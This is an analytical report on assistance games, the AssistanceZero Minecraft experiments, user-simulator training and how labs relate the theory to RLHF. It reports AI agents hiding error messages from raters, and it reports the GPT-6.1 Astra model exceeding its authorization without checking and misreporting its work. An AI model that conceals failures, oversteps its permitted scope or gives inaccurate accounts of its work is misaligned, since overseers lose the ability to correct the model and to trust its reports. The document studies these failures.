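score(a) = Q(h, a) + c · π(a | h) · √(Σ N(h, b)) / (1 + N(h, a))

Here h is the history, Q is the average value found for the action so far, π is the network's first impression of it, N counts how often the search has tried an action, the sum runs over all actions b, and c is a constant. The first term favours actions that have done well. The second favours actions that look promising but that the search has rarely tried. The program then draws a human action from the fourth output, works out the new arrangement of blocks, and estimates the reward by averaging over the predicted goal:

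R̂ = Σ R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) · p(θ | h′)

Here h′ is the history with both players' new actions added. The goal prediction has to use the person's new action because that action is evidence about the goal.

The program repeats these steps until it reaches a situation it has not yet examined. It then gets the value of that situation from the network and uses that value to update Q for the actions that led there. During training, it runs 100 simulations before each move.

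Training moves the network's initial action choices towards the actions the search favoured, and its predictions towards the true house and the person's actual next action. The training program can check every guess because the researchers chose the house. A company can't do that with live users, whose goals nobody has written down, so this kind of training needs tasks with goals set in advance.

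The assistant learned some useful behaviour that nobody had programmed. In one game it built the walls a block too high. When the person broke one block of the extra row, the assistant removed the others. That one correction had changed its prediction for the whole row, so breaking the remaining blocks now had a positive expected reward. The assistant needed memory to do this. A version of the network without memory built −0.6% of the house, so its mistakes slightly outweighed its contributions.

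In the last row of the table, the trained assistant did equally well without searching during the test, so the computationally heavy planning can be done during training. Lazarski and Fisac's objection that planning over beliefs is too slow during an interaction therefore applies less to an assistant trained this way.

### Models of the player

The results so far depend on a simulated person. To find a realistic one, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions. In half the sessions the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced player helped. They then compared eight models of a human player. Two models learned to build well from the reward alone. Three used behaviour cloning, which trains a network to predict the recorded people's actions. The other three used piKL, which adds tree search to a cloned model so that the simulated person acts like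 a human but still makes progress.

| Human model | Error in predicting real actions (cross-entropy) | House built after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, from reward | 12.23 | 96% | 100% |
| AlphaZero, from reward | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
| Behaviour cloning, all recordings | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
| piKL, all recordings | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 95% |

Cross-entropy measures how improbable people's actions were under a model. If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, guessing evenly among 20,000 actions would score 9.9. The PPO model scored worse than that, so it was useless for predicting what people do, although it built houses quickly and efficiently. The piKL model assigned people's actions a typical probability of about 14% and built at nearly the human pace.

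The choice of human model also affected the assistants. Laidlaw and colleagues trained one assistant with each human model and tested it with all eight. Assistants trained with the two reward-based models performed worst, and those trained with piKL generally performed best. This fits the theoretical warnings about human models. It also shows that 18 recorded sessions can be enough to build a useful human model for a narrow task, though nobody knows how many an open-ended assistant would need.

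### Comparison with imitation, and the study with real players

Laidlaw and colleagues next compared their method with the way companies commonly begin training assistants. They generated 10,000 games with a cloned human model and trained a network to predict the builder's actions without seeing the goal, much as a code-completion tool predicts a programmer's next line. They then fine-tuned this network to imitate the experienced helper, trying 540 combinations of settings.

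| Assistant | House completed | Building actions by the simulated person | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Prediction only | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuned on the helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

AssistanceZero saved the simulated person 66 actions, or 27%. But the comparison favours it because it had trained with the same piKL model that simulated the person in the test. It had also trained for about 8 million time steps, whereas the fine-tuned assistant was trained only to imitate recordings of one helper.

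The experiment did not include a comparison with RLHF, because raters would have had to judge single actions. More than half of these are movements, and it is hard to tell whether a step to the left was better than a step up. The experiment therefore shows that an assistance game can beat imitation, but not that it can beat the full method that companies use.

The human study is stronger evidence because the assistant had not encountered the participants before. Laidlaw and colleagues gave each of 16 participants a different house, new to both the programs and the human helper. Each participant built the house once for practice and then four more times: alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human. The order varied between participants so getting used to the house would not favour one condition, and nobody told them which assistant they had.

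Participants rated helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 5, giving the fine-tuned assistant 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human expert 4.0. The margins of error were between 0.3 and 0.5 at 90% confidence, so the gap between the two programs is unlikely to be chance. Participants also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05, one-sided). The paper shows the size of this reduction only in a chart, and the 27% figure comes from simulation, not from real people.

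A study of sixteen people can detect a large average difference but would probably miss rare failures. If an assistant did something harmful in one session out of 100, a study with 16 sessions would have an 85% chance of missing it. The players also had a fixed blueprint in front of them, while users of a general assistant often change their minds or start without a clear goal.

### What the experiment cost

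Laidlaw and colleagues don't report how many chips they used or for how long, but their settings allow an estimate. The network has six residual blocks. If each contains two convolutions, as in the standard design, with 5 × 5 × 5 filters and 64 channels, the blocks have

6 × 2 × 5³ × 64² ≈ 6.1 million parameters

and the other parts bring the total to about 6.2 million. The network applies nearly all of them at each of the 1,100 locations, so evaluating one situation takes about

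2 × (6.2 × 10⁶) × 1,100 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP

Training ran for 500 rounds. In each round, 256 copies of the game advanced by 64 steps, with 100 simulations per step:

500 × 256 × 64 × 100 ≈ 8.2 × 10⁸ evaluations

The assistant's search therefore took about 1.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The simulated person also searched. If that search took as much compute, and the learning itself took roughly another 10¹⁸ FLOP, the total is about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

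| Share of an H100's maximum rate achieved | Time on one H100 | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 17 hours | About $33 |
| 5% | 135 hours | About $270 |
| 1% | 28 days | About $1,350 |

The lower rates are more realistic because small networks and game simulators leave a large chip idle much of the time. PyPI's *Minecraft Building Assistance Game*, the published guide to the code, loads a saved assistant numbered 2,000 rather than 500. If that number counts training rounds, the released version took four times as much computing and cost about $5,400 at the lowest rate. Even that is less than a quarter of 1% of CHAI's yearly grant. The largest training run with a published estimate used about 20 million times as many operations as the 500-round version.

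The 16 participants received $20 each, $320 in total, so most of the money must have paid for researchers' time. If each of the paper's eight authors had spent a quarter of a year on it, their time would have cost $200,000 to $400,000, at the $100,000 to $200,000 a year assumed earlier for a researcher. The work drew on Open Philanthropy's grant to CHAI, a National Science Foundation grant to Dragan, and personal fellowships.

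The work also took time. The same eight people presented an earlier version, tested only on simulated humans, at a 2024 workshop, about a year before the full paper appeared in the proceedings of a July 2025 conference. Judging by the two abstracts, the main addition was a study with real players, for which the researchers needed participants and a working link to Minecraft more than chips.

### Gensyn's reuse of the code

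The most widespread use of AssistanceZero came from Gensyn, a company outside the frontier laboratories that builds a network for training AI on many people's computers. It released a Minecraft assistant called BlockAssist. According to Gensyn's *Introducing BlockAssist*, the assistant follows the AssistanceZero setup, with a hidden goal, a network that predicts human actions and rewards, and tree search. The original research code is also packaged on PyPI, the public index of Python software, where its last release was on 27 October 2025 (PyPI, 2025).

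In Gensyn's *BlockAssist*, a user played a building session, and the program then used the recording to train a model on the user's own machine. The user uploaded the model to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and Gensyn recorded the contribution on its test network. The example model file is 20 megabytes, enough for about 5 million parameters at the usual 4 bytes each, which is close to the estimate for the original network.

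Over 1,000 models on Hugging Face cite the AssistanceZero paper. Blockchain.News' *Gensyn claims 500,000 models trained* (2025) reports a larger figure from a Gensyn post that linked to the BlockAssist code, but it is unclear from the post whether all 500,000 were Minecraft assistants. Gensyn also ran a leaderboard, which gave people a reason to upload models whether or not the assistants were any good. The models are also small, and each is trained on one player's sessions, which is very different from training a single model on half a million players.

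BlockAssist may also have departed from the theory. The example model's name contains "bc", the usual abbreviation for behaviour cloning, and Gensyn has said elsewhere that the program learns by mimicking its users. An assistant that copies a builder is closer to the imitation methods that AssistanceZero outperformed than to a solution of the game.

Gensyn's second product, CodeAssist, applied the idea to programming exercises. Gensyn's *Introducing CodeAssist* presents it as an early demonstration of assistance games in professional coding. A fixed language model, Qwen2.5, wrote the code, and a small trainable model learned when to step in and what kind of help to give. In one user's upload, dongqn69's *codeassist*, the trainable model is a 3.71-megabyte file, which has room for fewer than a million parameters.

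The rewards depended on how the user reacted. Gensyn's *Using CodeAssist* explains that code left alone counted as a success, code edited after a short delay as a smaller success, and code deleted at once as a serious failure. Unlike in an assistance game, the reward depended on the user's approval rather than on their hidden goal, so a faulty line that the user overlooked got the same reward as a correct one. The guide advises users to leave a bad suggestion in place for a while, because deleting everything immediately teaches the assistant to stop acting, which was also the problem with PPO in Minecraft.

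Gensyn promised regular technical reports when it announced CodeAssist, but its launch announcements for CodeAssist and BlockAssist don't include any test of whether the assistants helped anyone. Gensyn now lists both products in an archive of software that it no longer actively maintains.

### Training language models against simulated users

Laidlaw and colleagues end their paper with a plan for language models, in which the messages in a conversation are the players' actions. Their most concrete version is a coding assistant whose hidden goal is a set of tests that the finished program must pass. If the simulated user could not see some of the tests either, the assistant would gain by finding bugs the user had missed, an incentive that CodeAssist's rewards lack.

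Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, carried out much of this plan at Berkeley, although they describe the setting as partially observable rather than as an assistance game. They gave a simulated user an intent, such as having a text rewritten concisely, and showed the assistant only the conversation, which lasted at most five exchanges. Two other language models, given the intent, then scored the whole conversation from 0 to 10, and the researchers used the scores to train the assistant by reinforcement learning.

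The assistants had 3 billion parameters, with a second set at 1.5 billion. The user simulators had 14 billion, and the judges had 24 and 32 billion. If every model processes each token once and the assistant is also trained on it, about 15% of the computation goes to the 3-billion-parameter assistant and the rest goes to the user simulator and the judges.

The main runs differed only in the simulator. The simplest simulator was a language model told to play a user. Two refinements gave it real opening messages or added personality descriptions such as impatience. The fourth simulator was a model fine-tuned on what people had typed in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with older OpenAI models. The next table shows how often each trained assistant beat the original on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations with a checklist for judging the final reply.

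| Simulated user during training | Wins against the untrained assistant | Checklist items satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 51.1% |
| Role-play | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| Role-play with real opening messages | 59.9% | 56.6% |
| Role-play with personalities as well | 61.3% | 57.7% |
| Fine-tuned on real users | 68.4% | 61.5% |

In a study with 283 participants, the assistant trained on simple role-play won 51% of comparisons with the untrained one, no better than chance. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58%. The role-play assistant had earned higher rewards during training, but those gains disappeared with real people, who are less cooperative and less predictable than a language model playing a user.

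The Minecraft experiments had the same result on a smaller scale, with the assistants that practised on unrealistic human models doing worst. But Suh and colleagues succeeded with a model-free method, the kind that failed in Minecraft. A likely reason is that a pretrained language model already gives sensible replies, so some of its early attempts succeed. If so, a laboratory could do without AssistanceZero's search, but it would still need realistic human models.

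Using more computing to run a larger simulator clearly improved the assistant only when the simulator had been fine-tuned on data from real users. With fine-tuned simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the assistant's win rate against the original was 67.9%, 68.4% and 75.0%. With role-playing simulators, increasing the size from 14 to 32 billion parameters made no clear difference. Public data from real users was therefore more useful to a university group than a larger chip budget. But the WildChat data used for training ends in May 2024, and a laboratory has far more records, from people using its current models.

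Other groups have tried to simulate the user with less computing or more realistically. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, a 2026 paper on assistants with 1.5 billion parameters, the simulated user supplies the reward along with its replies. This replaces a separate judge of 14 billion parameters, which would take more than half of the computing by the rule of thumb above. The assistants trained this way also outperformed those trained with the judge. A possible drawback is that a reward based on the simulated user's own reaction gives the assistant a reason to please that user, which is an incentive the assistance game was supposed to remove.

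*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) deals with users who lose patience. The training program removes details from a request, and the assistant must recover them by questioning a simulated user who may stop answering. In the test with people, each participant worked through six target images, and the assistant asked a question every turn, up to 15, until the participant ended the exchange. Because the assistant always asks, this design tests which questions are useful but not whether the assistant can tell when not to ask one.

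*CollabLLM* (2025) also trains on simulated conversations. In its trial of a writing assistant, users had to rate the last three exchanges together from 1 to 10 before they could continue, and the form listed useful follow-up questions among the reasons for a high score. Unlike a rating of a single reply, this rating can reflect whether a clarifying question improved the replies that followed. However, it measures satisfaction with the conversation, not the quality of the finished document.

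Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' assistant weighs the value of a question before asking it, and reasons during the conversation instead of learning from rewards. They define a "conversational assistance game" for it, in which either side can end the exchange. As a precaution, they also test the assistant with a simulated user that differs from the assistant's own model of the user, which the main simulated tests of AssistanceZero did not do.

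*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* belongs to a line of work in which the assistant tries to increase what the person is able to do, instead of inferring their goal. This quantity is called empowerment, and researchers usually measure it by how many different outcomes the person can reliably bring about. For the user who wants a sales chart by month or by region, such an assistant might clean the data and set up both charts so that the user can produce either with one command. The assistant needs no prior over goals, which removes the risk of using a wrong one. But the empowerment objective doesn't reward choosing the right chart when the user's wish is obvious, and extra options are of little use to someone who just wants the job done.

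The assistants in all these experiments are far from frontier models. Suh and colleagues found the greatest benefit in creative writing, role-playing and editing, and no significant difference between the two main simulators in mathematics or coding, where success depends more on solving the problem than on understanding the user. A frontier model might gain less from such training, or it might gain more because it can act on subtle hints that a 3-billion-parameter model would miss.

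The experiments also measure helpfulness, through actions saved, comparisons won and users' ratings. They do not test whether an assistant lets a person overrule it or refrains from deceiving whoever scores its work, although CHAI's researchers value the theory most for those properties. Suh and colleagues did take a precaution against the second problem by using different judges for training and for WildBench, since an assistant can learn the biases of the judge that rewards it.

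## What laboratories' own documents show about the theory's use in training

Frontier laboratories publish research papers, system cards that report tests of new models, and specifications that describe how they want their models to behave. None of these documents fully describes how a model was trained, so a laboratory could use an idea without revealing it. On the public record, no frontier laboratory trains a production model by solving an assistance game. Google DeepMind cites the theory in a research plan. OpenAI and Anthropic want some of the same behaviour from their models, such as acting on what a user meant, but they describe other ways of getting it.

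### Published training practice

The most explicit reference is in DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a plan for preventing severe harm from highly capable AI. The plan discusses corrigibility, meaning that a system cooperates when its developers or users correct it. It cites the 2016 CIRL paper and a 2020 paper by Rohin Shah and colleagues for the suggestion that a system could gain some of corrigibility's benefits by being uncertain about its goal and learning it from people. It cites Shah's paper again when proposing that an agent clarify the user's preferences before starting a task.

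The plan presents these ideas as design choices that would help but could not ensure safety on their own. DeepMind relies mainly on amplified oversight, in which AI systems help people judge the work of other AI systems, and on monitoring models in use. The plan adds that developers could train a model to be corrigible through their choice of data and rewards, without changing the algorithm. If DeepMind did this, it would pursue the aim of the off-switch research without using its mechanism.

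OpenAI's Model Spec sets out the behaviour the company wants from its models. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) treats a misunderstood task as one way for an assistant to pursue the wrong objective. The assistant should consider which of its actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and ask clarifying questions as appropriate. An assistance game leads to similar advice, because a question is worth asking only if the answer could change what the assistant does. But the Spec leaves this judgement to the model and specifies neither a prior over goals nor a penalty for asking. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by thezvi, lists asking clarifying questions as a guideline in the February 2025 version, the lowest level of authority.

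A larger difference is the model's objective. In an assistance game, the machine's only objective is the person's reward, and an instruction is evidence about that reward. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, but that it does not want its models to pursue this goal autonomously. They should instead follow a chain of command of the Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. An instruction therefore has authority in itself, even if the model suspects that following it will disappoint the person who gave it.

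Anthropic writes that the constitution for its Claude models plays "a crucial role in our training process" (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026, *Claude's Constitution*). Azar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic uses the constitution to produce artificial training data and to rank responses. If a language model does the ranking, as in Anthropic's earlier Constitutional AI method, the process is RLHF with a written document and a model in place of human raters.

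*Anthropic revises Claude’s ‘Constitution,’ and hints at chatbot consciousness* quotes a passage that tells Claude to look for the most plausible interpretation of what its principals (the parties it works for) want. An assistance game requires the same kind of inference. But the standard game has one person with one hidden goal, while Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* names three principals: Anthropic, the businesses that build on Claude, and the end users. The standard game therefore doesn't cover what to do when a business and its customer want different things.

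System cards give less detail about training methods. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model's better alignment to changes ranging from the composition of its pretraining data to how its behaviour was graded during reinforcement learning. The change in grading could have involved scoring whole conversations against a user's hidden goal, which would be close to an assistance game, but the description is too general to confirm or exclude this.

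### RLHF as a restricted assistance game

RLHF and assistance games have a precise mathematical relation, which Shah and his colleagues set out in 2020. They compared assistance with reward learning, the broader family of methods that learn a reward from people and then act on it. Any problem of this kind is an assistance game with extra restrictions:

| Part of the game | In general | With the restrictions |
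|---|---|---|
| What the person can do | Act, instruct, correct, answer | Only answer the machine's queries, such as which of two outputs is better |
| When the machine learns about θ | Throughout | Only in a first phase, before it acts |
| What the person does while the machine acts | Anything | Nothing |
| What the machine needs to remember about θ | Its whole belief b | One average reward |

The last row follows from the others. Once the person stops providing information, the machine's belief b stays fixed. The best policy then maximises

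E[ Σₜ γᵗ R̄(sₜ, aₜ) ], where R̄(s, a) = Σ b(θ) · R(s, a; θ)

and the second sum runs over the possible goals. The machine loses nothing by replacing its uncertainty with the single reward function R̄. This is the theoretical justification for training one reward model and treating its scores as the goal.

The justification fails if the person can still provide information. In the chart example, where the user wants chart A with probability 0.7, the average reward is 4 for drawing A, −4 for drawing B and −1 for asking. A machine that has only these averages draws A. A machine that keeps its belief about which chart the user wants asks first and has an expected reward of 9, as calculated earlier, so averaging too early lowers the expected reward by 5.

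Shah and his colleagues identified three benefits of dropping the restrictions. The machine can choose questions by their relevance to what it will do next. It can make plans that depend on later feedback, such as cleaning the sales data while the user is at lunch and asking about the chart afterwards. And it can learn from ordinary actions as well as from answers. Allowing only comparisons is a severe restriction because, as DeepMind notes in its plan, each comparison provides at most one bit of information, however much thought the rater put into it.

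*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) similarly concludes that a separate reward model limits how an agent can reason about what it knows of people's preferences, and that the tighter integration in CIRL might remove that limit.

RLHF for a language model involves two unknowns, and the restricted game describes only one of them. The reward model estimates what people generally consider a good reply, which training can settle in advance. What a particular user wants is still unknown when the conversation starts. If a laboratory trains on whole conversations and scores each one by how well it met that user's goal, the assistant can learn to ask what the user wants, even with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. When a simulator fixes the user's behaviour, this training is an approximate way to solve an assistance game. It differs from ordinary RLHF mainly in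 how much of the conversation the reward covers and whose goal it measures.

### Where RLHF came from

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) is the standard reference for RLHF. Two of its six authors gave OpenAI as their affiliation and three gave DeepMind. The paper says that its algorithm follows the same basic approach as two papers by Riad Akrour and colleagues, from 2012 and 2014, and that its way of collecting feedback closely follows a 2012 paper by Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli. All three earlier papers are older than CHAI, although CHAI's supporters sometimes credit it with much of the early work behind RLHF.

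Later in the same discussion, Christiano and colleagues said that their work "could also be seen" as an instance of CIRL in which the person can act only by stating preferences. They did not claim that one led to the other. They also cited Stuart Russell, among others, for the concern that AI systems may pursue objectives that conflict with human values. Berkeley researchers therefore contributed to the motivation and supplied one interpretation of the method, but Christiano and colleagues credited others with the algorithm.

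RLHF does have a connection to assistance research outside Berkeley. Alan Fern, Wilson's co-author, was also lead author on the 2014 paper about the hidden-goal model of assistance.

In the 2017 experiments, people compared pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game. A neural network learned a reward from these comparisons while the agent trained on that reward, and people kept comparing new clips of the agent throughout training. With 700 comparisons, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed. The researchers also used 900 comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do backflips in less than an hour, though nobody had written a reward for backflips.

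Collecting all the feedback at the start worked badly. In Pong, it sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to score, so rallies went on indefinitely. Christiano and colleagues concluded that feedback has to continue during training. Their method is therefore less restricted than a strict two-phase game, although the machine still gets feedback only from comparisons.

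Christiano and colleagues estimated that one Atari run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labour at the US minimum wage. A university could have paid for many such runs, so a difference in budgets does not explain why this work came from two companies, though a later difference may explain why companies rather than universities applied it to large language models.

The 2017 paper also contains a simple model of human raters, which assumes that they usually choose according to the reward, as in the Bradley–Terry model, but answer at random 10% of the time. Under this model, raters choose the wrong clip in 5% of comparisons even when the other is far better. Like an assistance game, RLHF has always needed an assumption about how people's goals lead to their behaviour, but its assumption covers a much smaller range of behaviour.

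### Former students at laboratories

DeepMind's plan is the clearest case of people bringing the theory into a laboratory. Its authors include Shah, Dragan and Scott Emmons, who have all worked at CHAI. Shah says in *What's been happening in AI alignment* that, as a doctoral student there, he studied ways to specify good behaviour without writing a reward function.

Researchers already on a laboratory's payroll can bring in the theory without adding to the budget, but they change training only if they persuade colleagues to test the method and the tests go well. A technical report would show that this had happened if it described training a released model with a hidden goal, a shared reward and a model of the user. DeepMind's plan shows influence on a research agenda, but it gives assistance games a minor role even though some of the people who know the theory best helped to write it. Either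 these researchers think other methods are more promising, or the plan reflects the priorities of its many other authors.

### Uncertainty in reward models

A laboratory could also keep RLHF and make the reward model express uncertainty. Christiano and colleagues did part of this in the 2017 paper. They trained several reward predictors, usually three, and sent raters the pairs of clips on which the predictors disagreed most. This improved performance on some tasks and worsened it on others. They wrote that it would be better to choose questions by the expected value of the information, as an assistance game does, but left this for future work.

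The uncertainty affected only the choice of clips. The agent trained on the average of the predictors, so their disagreement gave it no incentive to be cautious. A common modification subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the average. If three predictors score chart A at 10, 10 and −10, the average is 3.3 and the standard deviation is 9.4. Subtracting half the standard deviation lowers A's score to −1.4, below that of a question that all three score at −1.

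The penalty makes the assistant avoid risk but does not reward it for finding out what the user wants, so its behaviour resembles that of an assistance game for a different reason. If all three predictors gave a polite, useless remark a score of 0, the remark would rank above both the chart and the question.

Laboratories can afford the extra computing. If the assistant and each reward model have N parameters, the rule of thumb used earlier implies that using five reward models instead of one would raise the operations per token from 10N to 18N, or by 80%. Training the reward models would require further computing. DeepMind's plan describes such ensembles as often difficult to scale to language models. Researchers instead ask a model to state its confidence, check whether its answers agree with one another, or examine its internal activations.

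DeepMind wants to use this kind of uncertainty in AI judges, which evaluate other models during training and use. A judge that is cheap to run should detect when its verdict may be wrong and refer the case to more expensive oversight. If a wrong verdict is ten times as bad as a referral, the judge should refer any case in which its chance of error is above 10%. The reasoning is the same as in the off-switch game, but here the judge defers, and the assistant may remain as confident as before. A system card would show a fuller use of the theory if it reported that the assistant's own behaviour changed when its reward model was uncertain.

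### Practice with simulated users

Training against user simulators is the method closest to the theory, and Suh and colleagues have tested it on small models. To adopt this method, a laboratory would replace some of its single-reply training with whole conversations like those in their study.

Suppose that the assistant, the simulator and the judge each use 100 billion parameters per token, for a million conversations of 4,000 tokens each. The earlier formula gives:

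12 × 10¹¹ × (4 × 10⁹) ≈ 5 × 10²¹ FLOP

This costs about $54,000, assuming an H100 runs at 5% of its maximum rate and costs $2 per chip-hour. A project with ten times the computing would cost $540,000, less than 0.01% of what Anthropic spends in a year on training, research and internal use. Even if the estimate is a hundred times too low, a frontier laboratory could afford it.

Realistic user simulators are harder to get than chips. A laboratory can build them from its own conversation data, but it would have to respect users' privacy and guess goals that users never stated. It would also have to prevent the assistant from learning to exploit predictable patterns in the simulator's responses.

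Laboratories may already train on long conversations, but they would have commercial reasons to do so even if they had never read a paper about assistance games. A published training method should count as adoption only if it hides a goal from the assistant and bases the reward on whether the assistant achieves it. Simulation alone is weak evidence. OpenAI's safety overview mentions a simulation with over 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, its coding agent, but in connection with evaluating GPT-6 Astra, which does not show how OpenAI trained the model.

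### Diagnosing failures of RLHF

The theory can also help a laboratory that never solves an assistance game. On the podcast AXRP, Hadfield-Menell agreed with a description of assistance games as a method of analysis that helps designers notice problems in specifying what a system should do. He added that even supervised learning can be thought of as a language for specifying goals, which works well for tasks such as labelling images.

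*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses RLHF when raters see only part of what happened. In one of its cases, an agent installs software and can discard the error messages. When the log is empty, the installation may still have failed, and the paper assigns a probability to the rater suspecting this.

In a made-up example, a rater gives −5 when they see or suspect a failure and 0 when nothing appears wrong. If the agent hides its errors and the rater suspects a failure with probability q, the expected rating is −5q. At q = 0.2, hiding the errors raises the expected rating from −5 to −1. The agent gains from hiding errors whenever the rater is less than certain of a failure, so RLHF can train a model to deceive without anyone intending it.

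One remedy is to show the rater everything the agent did. For an agent that works for hours, the full log might have 100,000 tokens. An AI judge with 100 billion parameters could process it in about 50 chip-seconds at the 40% rate, for about three cents. A million such judgements would cost $28,000. A person would need about five hours to read the same log, so in practice a company would rely on AI judges or give people short extracts. Either method could miss something.

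DeepMind's plan gives a similar diagnosis. An overseer who knew everything the AI system knew and always judged it correctly could rule out misalignment. The plan aims to get closer to this standard by strengthening the overseer, for example by having AI systems debate each other in front of a judge. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, describes CIRL as a different approach to the same problem, one that tries to remove the system's incentive to game its overseer.

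This kind of influence is the hardest to detect. A laboratory might give its graders fuller logs because of the 2024 analysis, or because its engineers noticed dishonest reports themselves. A document that described a change in grading and cited the analysis would be good evidence. OpenAI said it changed grading for GPT-6 Astra but gave no details or reason, so its statement is not enough to show influence.

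### The argument that the theory is unnecessary

Many people who train language models would say they do not need an explicit game. A model trained on a large part of what people have written has already learned a great deal about what they usually mean. If someone asks it to "make this shorter", it can infer from the surrounding text whether the person wants a summary or a tighter edit, without using an explicit prior over goals or solving the equations for updating one.

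*RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences* (2020) found that agents trained by reinforcement learning picked up information about the preferences of people in their environment. The researchers could extract this information and use it to predict the preferences from less data. But they had not yet trained an agent to act on the predictions, so the result does not show that an agent with information about a preference will try to satisfy it.

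Laboratories may not need the theory to make AI systems defer to people, either. *The Oversight Game* (2025) models an AI agent and a person who share control, without making the agent uncertain about preferences or having it learn the person's reward. It examines when to use human oversight, given that people can check only a limited amount. It also cites a 2025 framework by Nayebi that provably satisfies criteria for corrigibility without requiring uncertainty about preferences. If these approaches work in practice, a laboratory could get deference without the difficult inference that assistance games depend on.

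An assistance game assumes that the person has a reward function for the machine to discover. Drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that no such function exists if some human values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale can rank them. A machine designed to be uncertain about which function a person has would then be uncertain about the wrong thing. This is a serious problem for a machine that has to weigh liberty against equality for a whole society, but it matters much less for one making a sales chart, because the user has a fairly definite goal and can recognise the right result.

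Critics who call an explicit game unnecessary are probably right if "explicit" means that the deployed model has to calculate a belief over goals. Even in Minecraft, the trained assistant did as well without searching through possible futures during the test. Their argument is weaker if "explicit" means that training must reward the model for achieving the user's actual goal over a whole interaction, because a model may infer intent very well and still fail to ask or defer if its training never rewarded either. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that general reasoning agents asked fewer clarifying questions as their reasoning effort went up, which suggests that greater ability does not automatically remove this problem.

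### GPT-6.1 Astra and exceeding authorization

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not meet the company's safety and alignment standards. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model fell short on staying within its scope and authorization and on telling users what work it had done. The model sometimes went beyond its permitted tasks without checking with the user.

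The model had also become better at avoiding what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Jain said it was difficult to balance staying in scope with pushing through obstacles. DeepMind had anticipated this kind of conflict in its plan, warning that a corrigible agent might check in more often than people want, and that users may prefer to give agents more autonomy as they become more reliable.

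An assistance game expresses this trade-off in numbers. Suppose that an agent could finish a task by using an outside service. That is worth 5 if the user would allow it and −50 if not, a question costs 1, and a refusal ends the task at 0. If the agent puts the chance of permission at 95%, acting at once is worth

0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 50 = 2.25

and asking is worth 0.95 × 5 − 1 = 3.75. The agent should ask unless it is more than 98% sure. But if a grader gives 5 for every finished task and never notices a violation, acting is worth 5 and asking is still worth 3.75. Training on that grader's scores teaches the agent not to ask.

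Solving the game with the right reward would therefore have helped if the model exceeded its scope because it was unsure what the user allowed, but less if it was confident and wrong. Even under the optimal policy, an agent that is 99% sure it has permission acts without asking, and the theory assumes that this confidence is justified.

Tests of the earlier GPT-6 Astra suggest that poor inference about what people want does not explain every failure. The UK's AI Security Institute tested that model in simulations, without OpenAI's standard safeguards. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and then took it anyway, because it judged the action harmless or because nobody had explicitly forbidden it. The model may have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation.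 But when it had already identified the limit, a better estimate of what people wanted would have helped little, and it needed training that made it act on what it had inferred.

The inaccurate reports are closer to the problem in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. If a grader relies on an agent's own account of its work, a flattering account can receive a higher reward than an honest one. In an assistance game, a false report is not rewarded for its own sake, but a laboratory would still need a grader that could find out what happened. Emmons and colleagues showed that even an assistant with the right goal can have reasons to withhold information.

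OpenAI plans to look for the root cause and to use reinforcement learning that rewards the correct behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. That would bring the reward closer to the one used in an assistance game, but OpenAI would not have to adopt the rest of the theory. The company could find out whether the rest would help by asking the model, before each action in a set of test tasks, how likely the user is to permit it. If most violations occurred when the model was confident but wrong that the user would permit the action, better modelling of users and training on when to ask would be promising. If the model usually gave a low estimate and acted anyway, better modelling of users would not be enough, and OpenAI would have to fix the reward or the way training generalises to new tasks.

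## Growth rates, past cases and whether the gap can close

A gap in research capacity between universities and companies is structural if it persists while each institution follows its ordinary incentives. One generous grant or one good year of hiring will narrow such a gap only briefly. Comparing growth rates is one way to test whether the gap is structural, because it widens when the larger budget grows faster, even if nobody intends it.

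### Grants and training runs

CHAI's main grant from Open Philanthropy rose from an average of $1.11 million a year in August 2016 to $2.39 million in January 2021. Over those 4.4 years, the annual growth factor was

(2.39 / 1.11)^(1/4.4) ≈ 1.19

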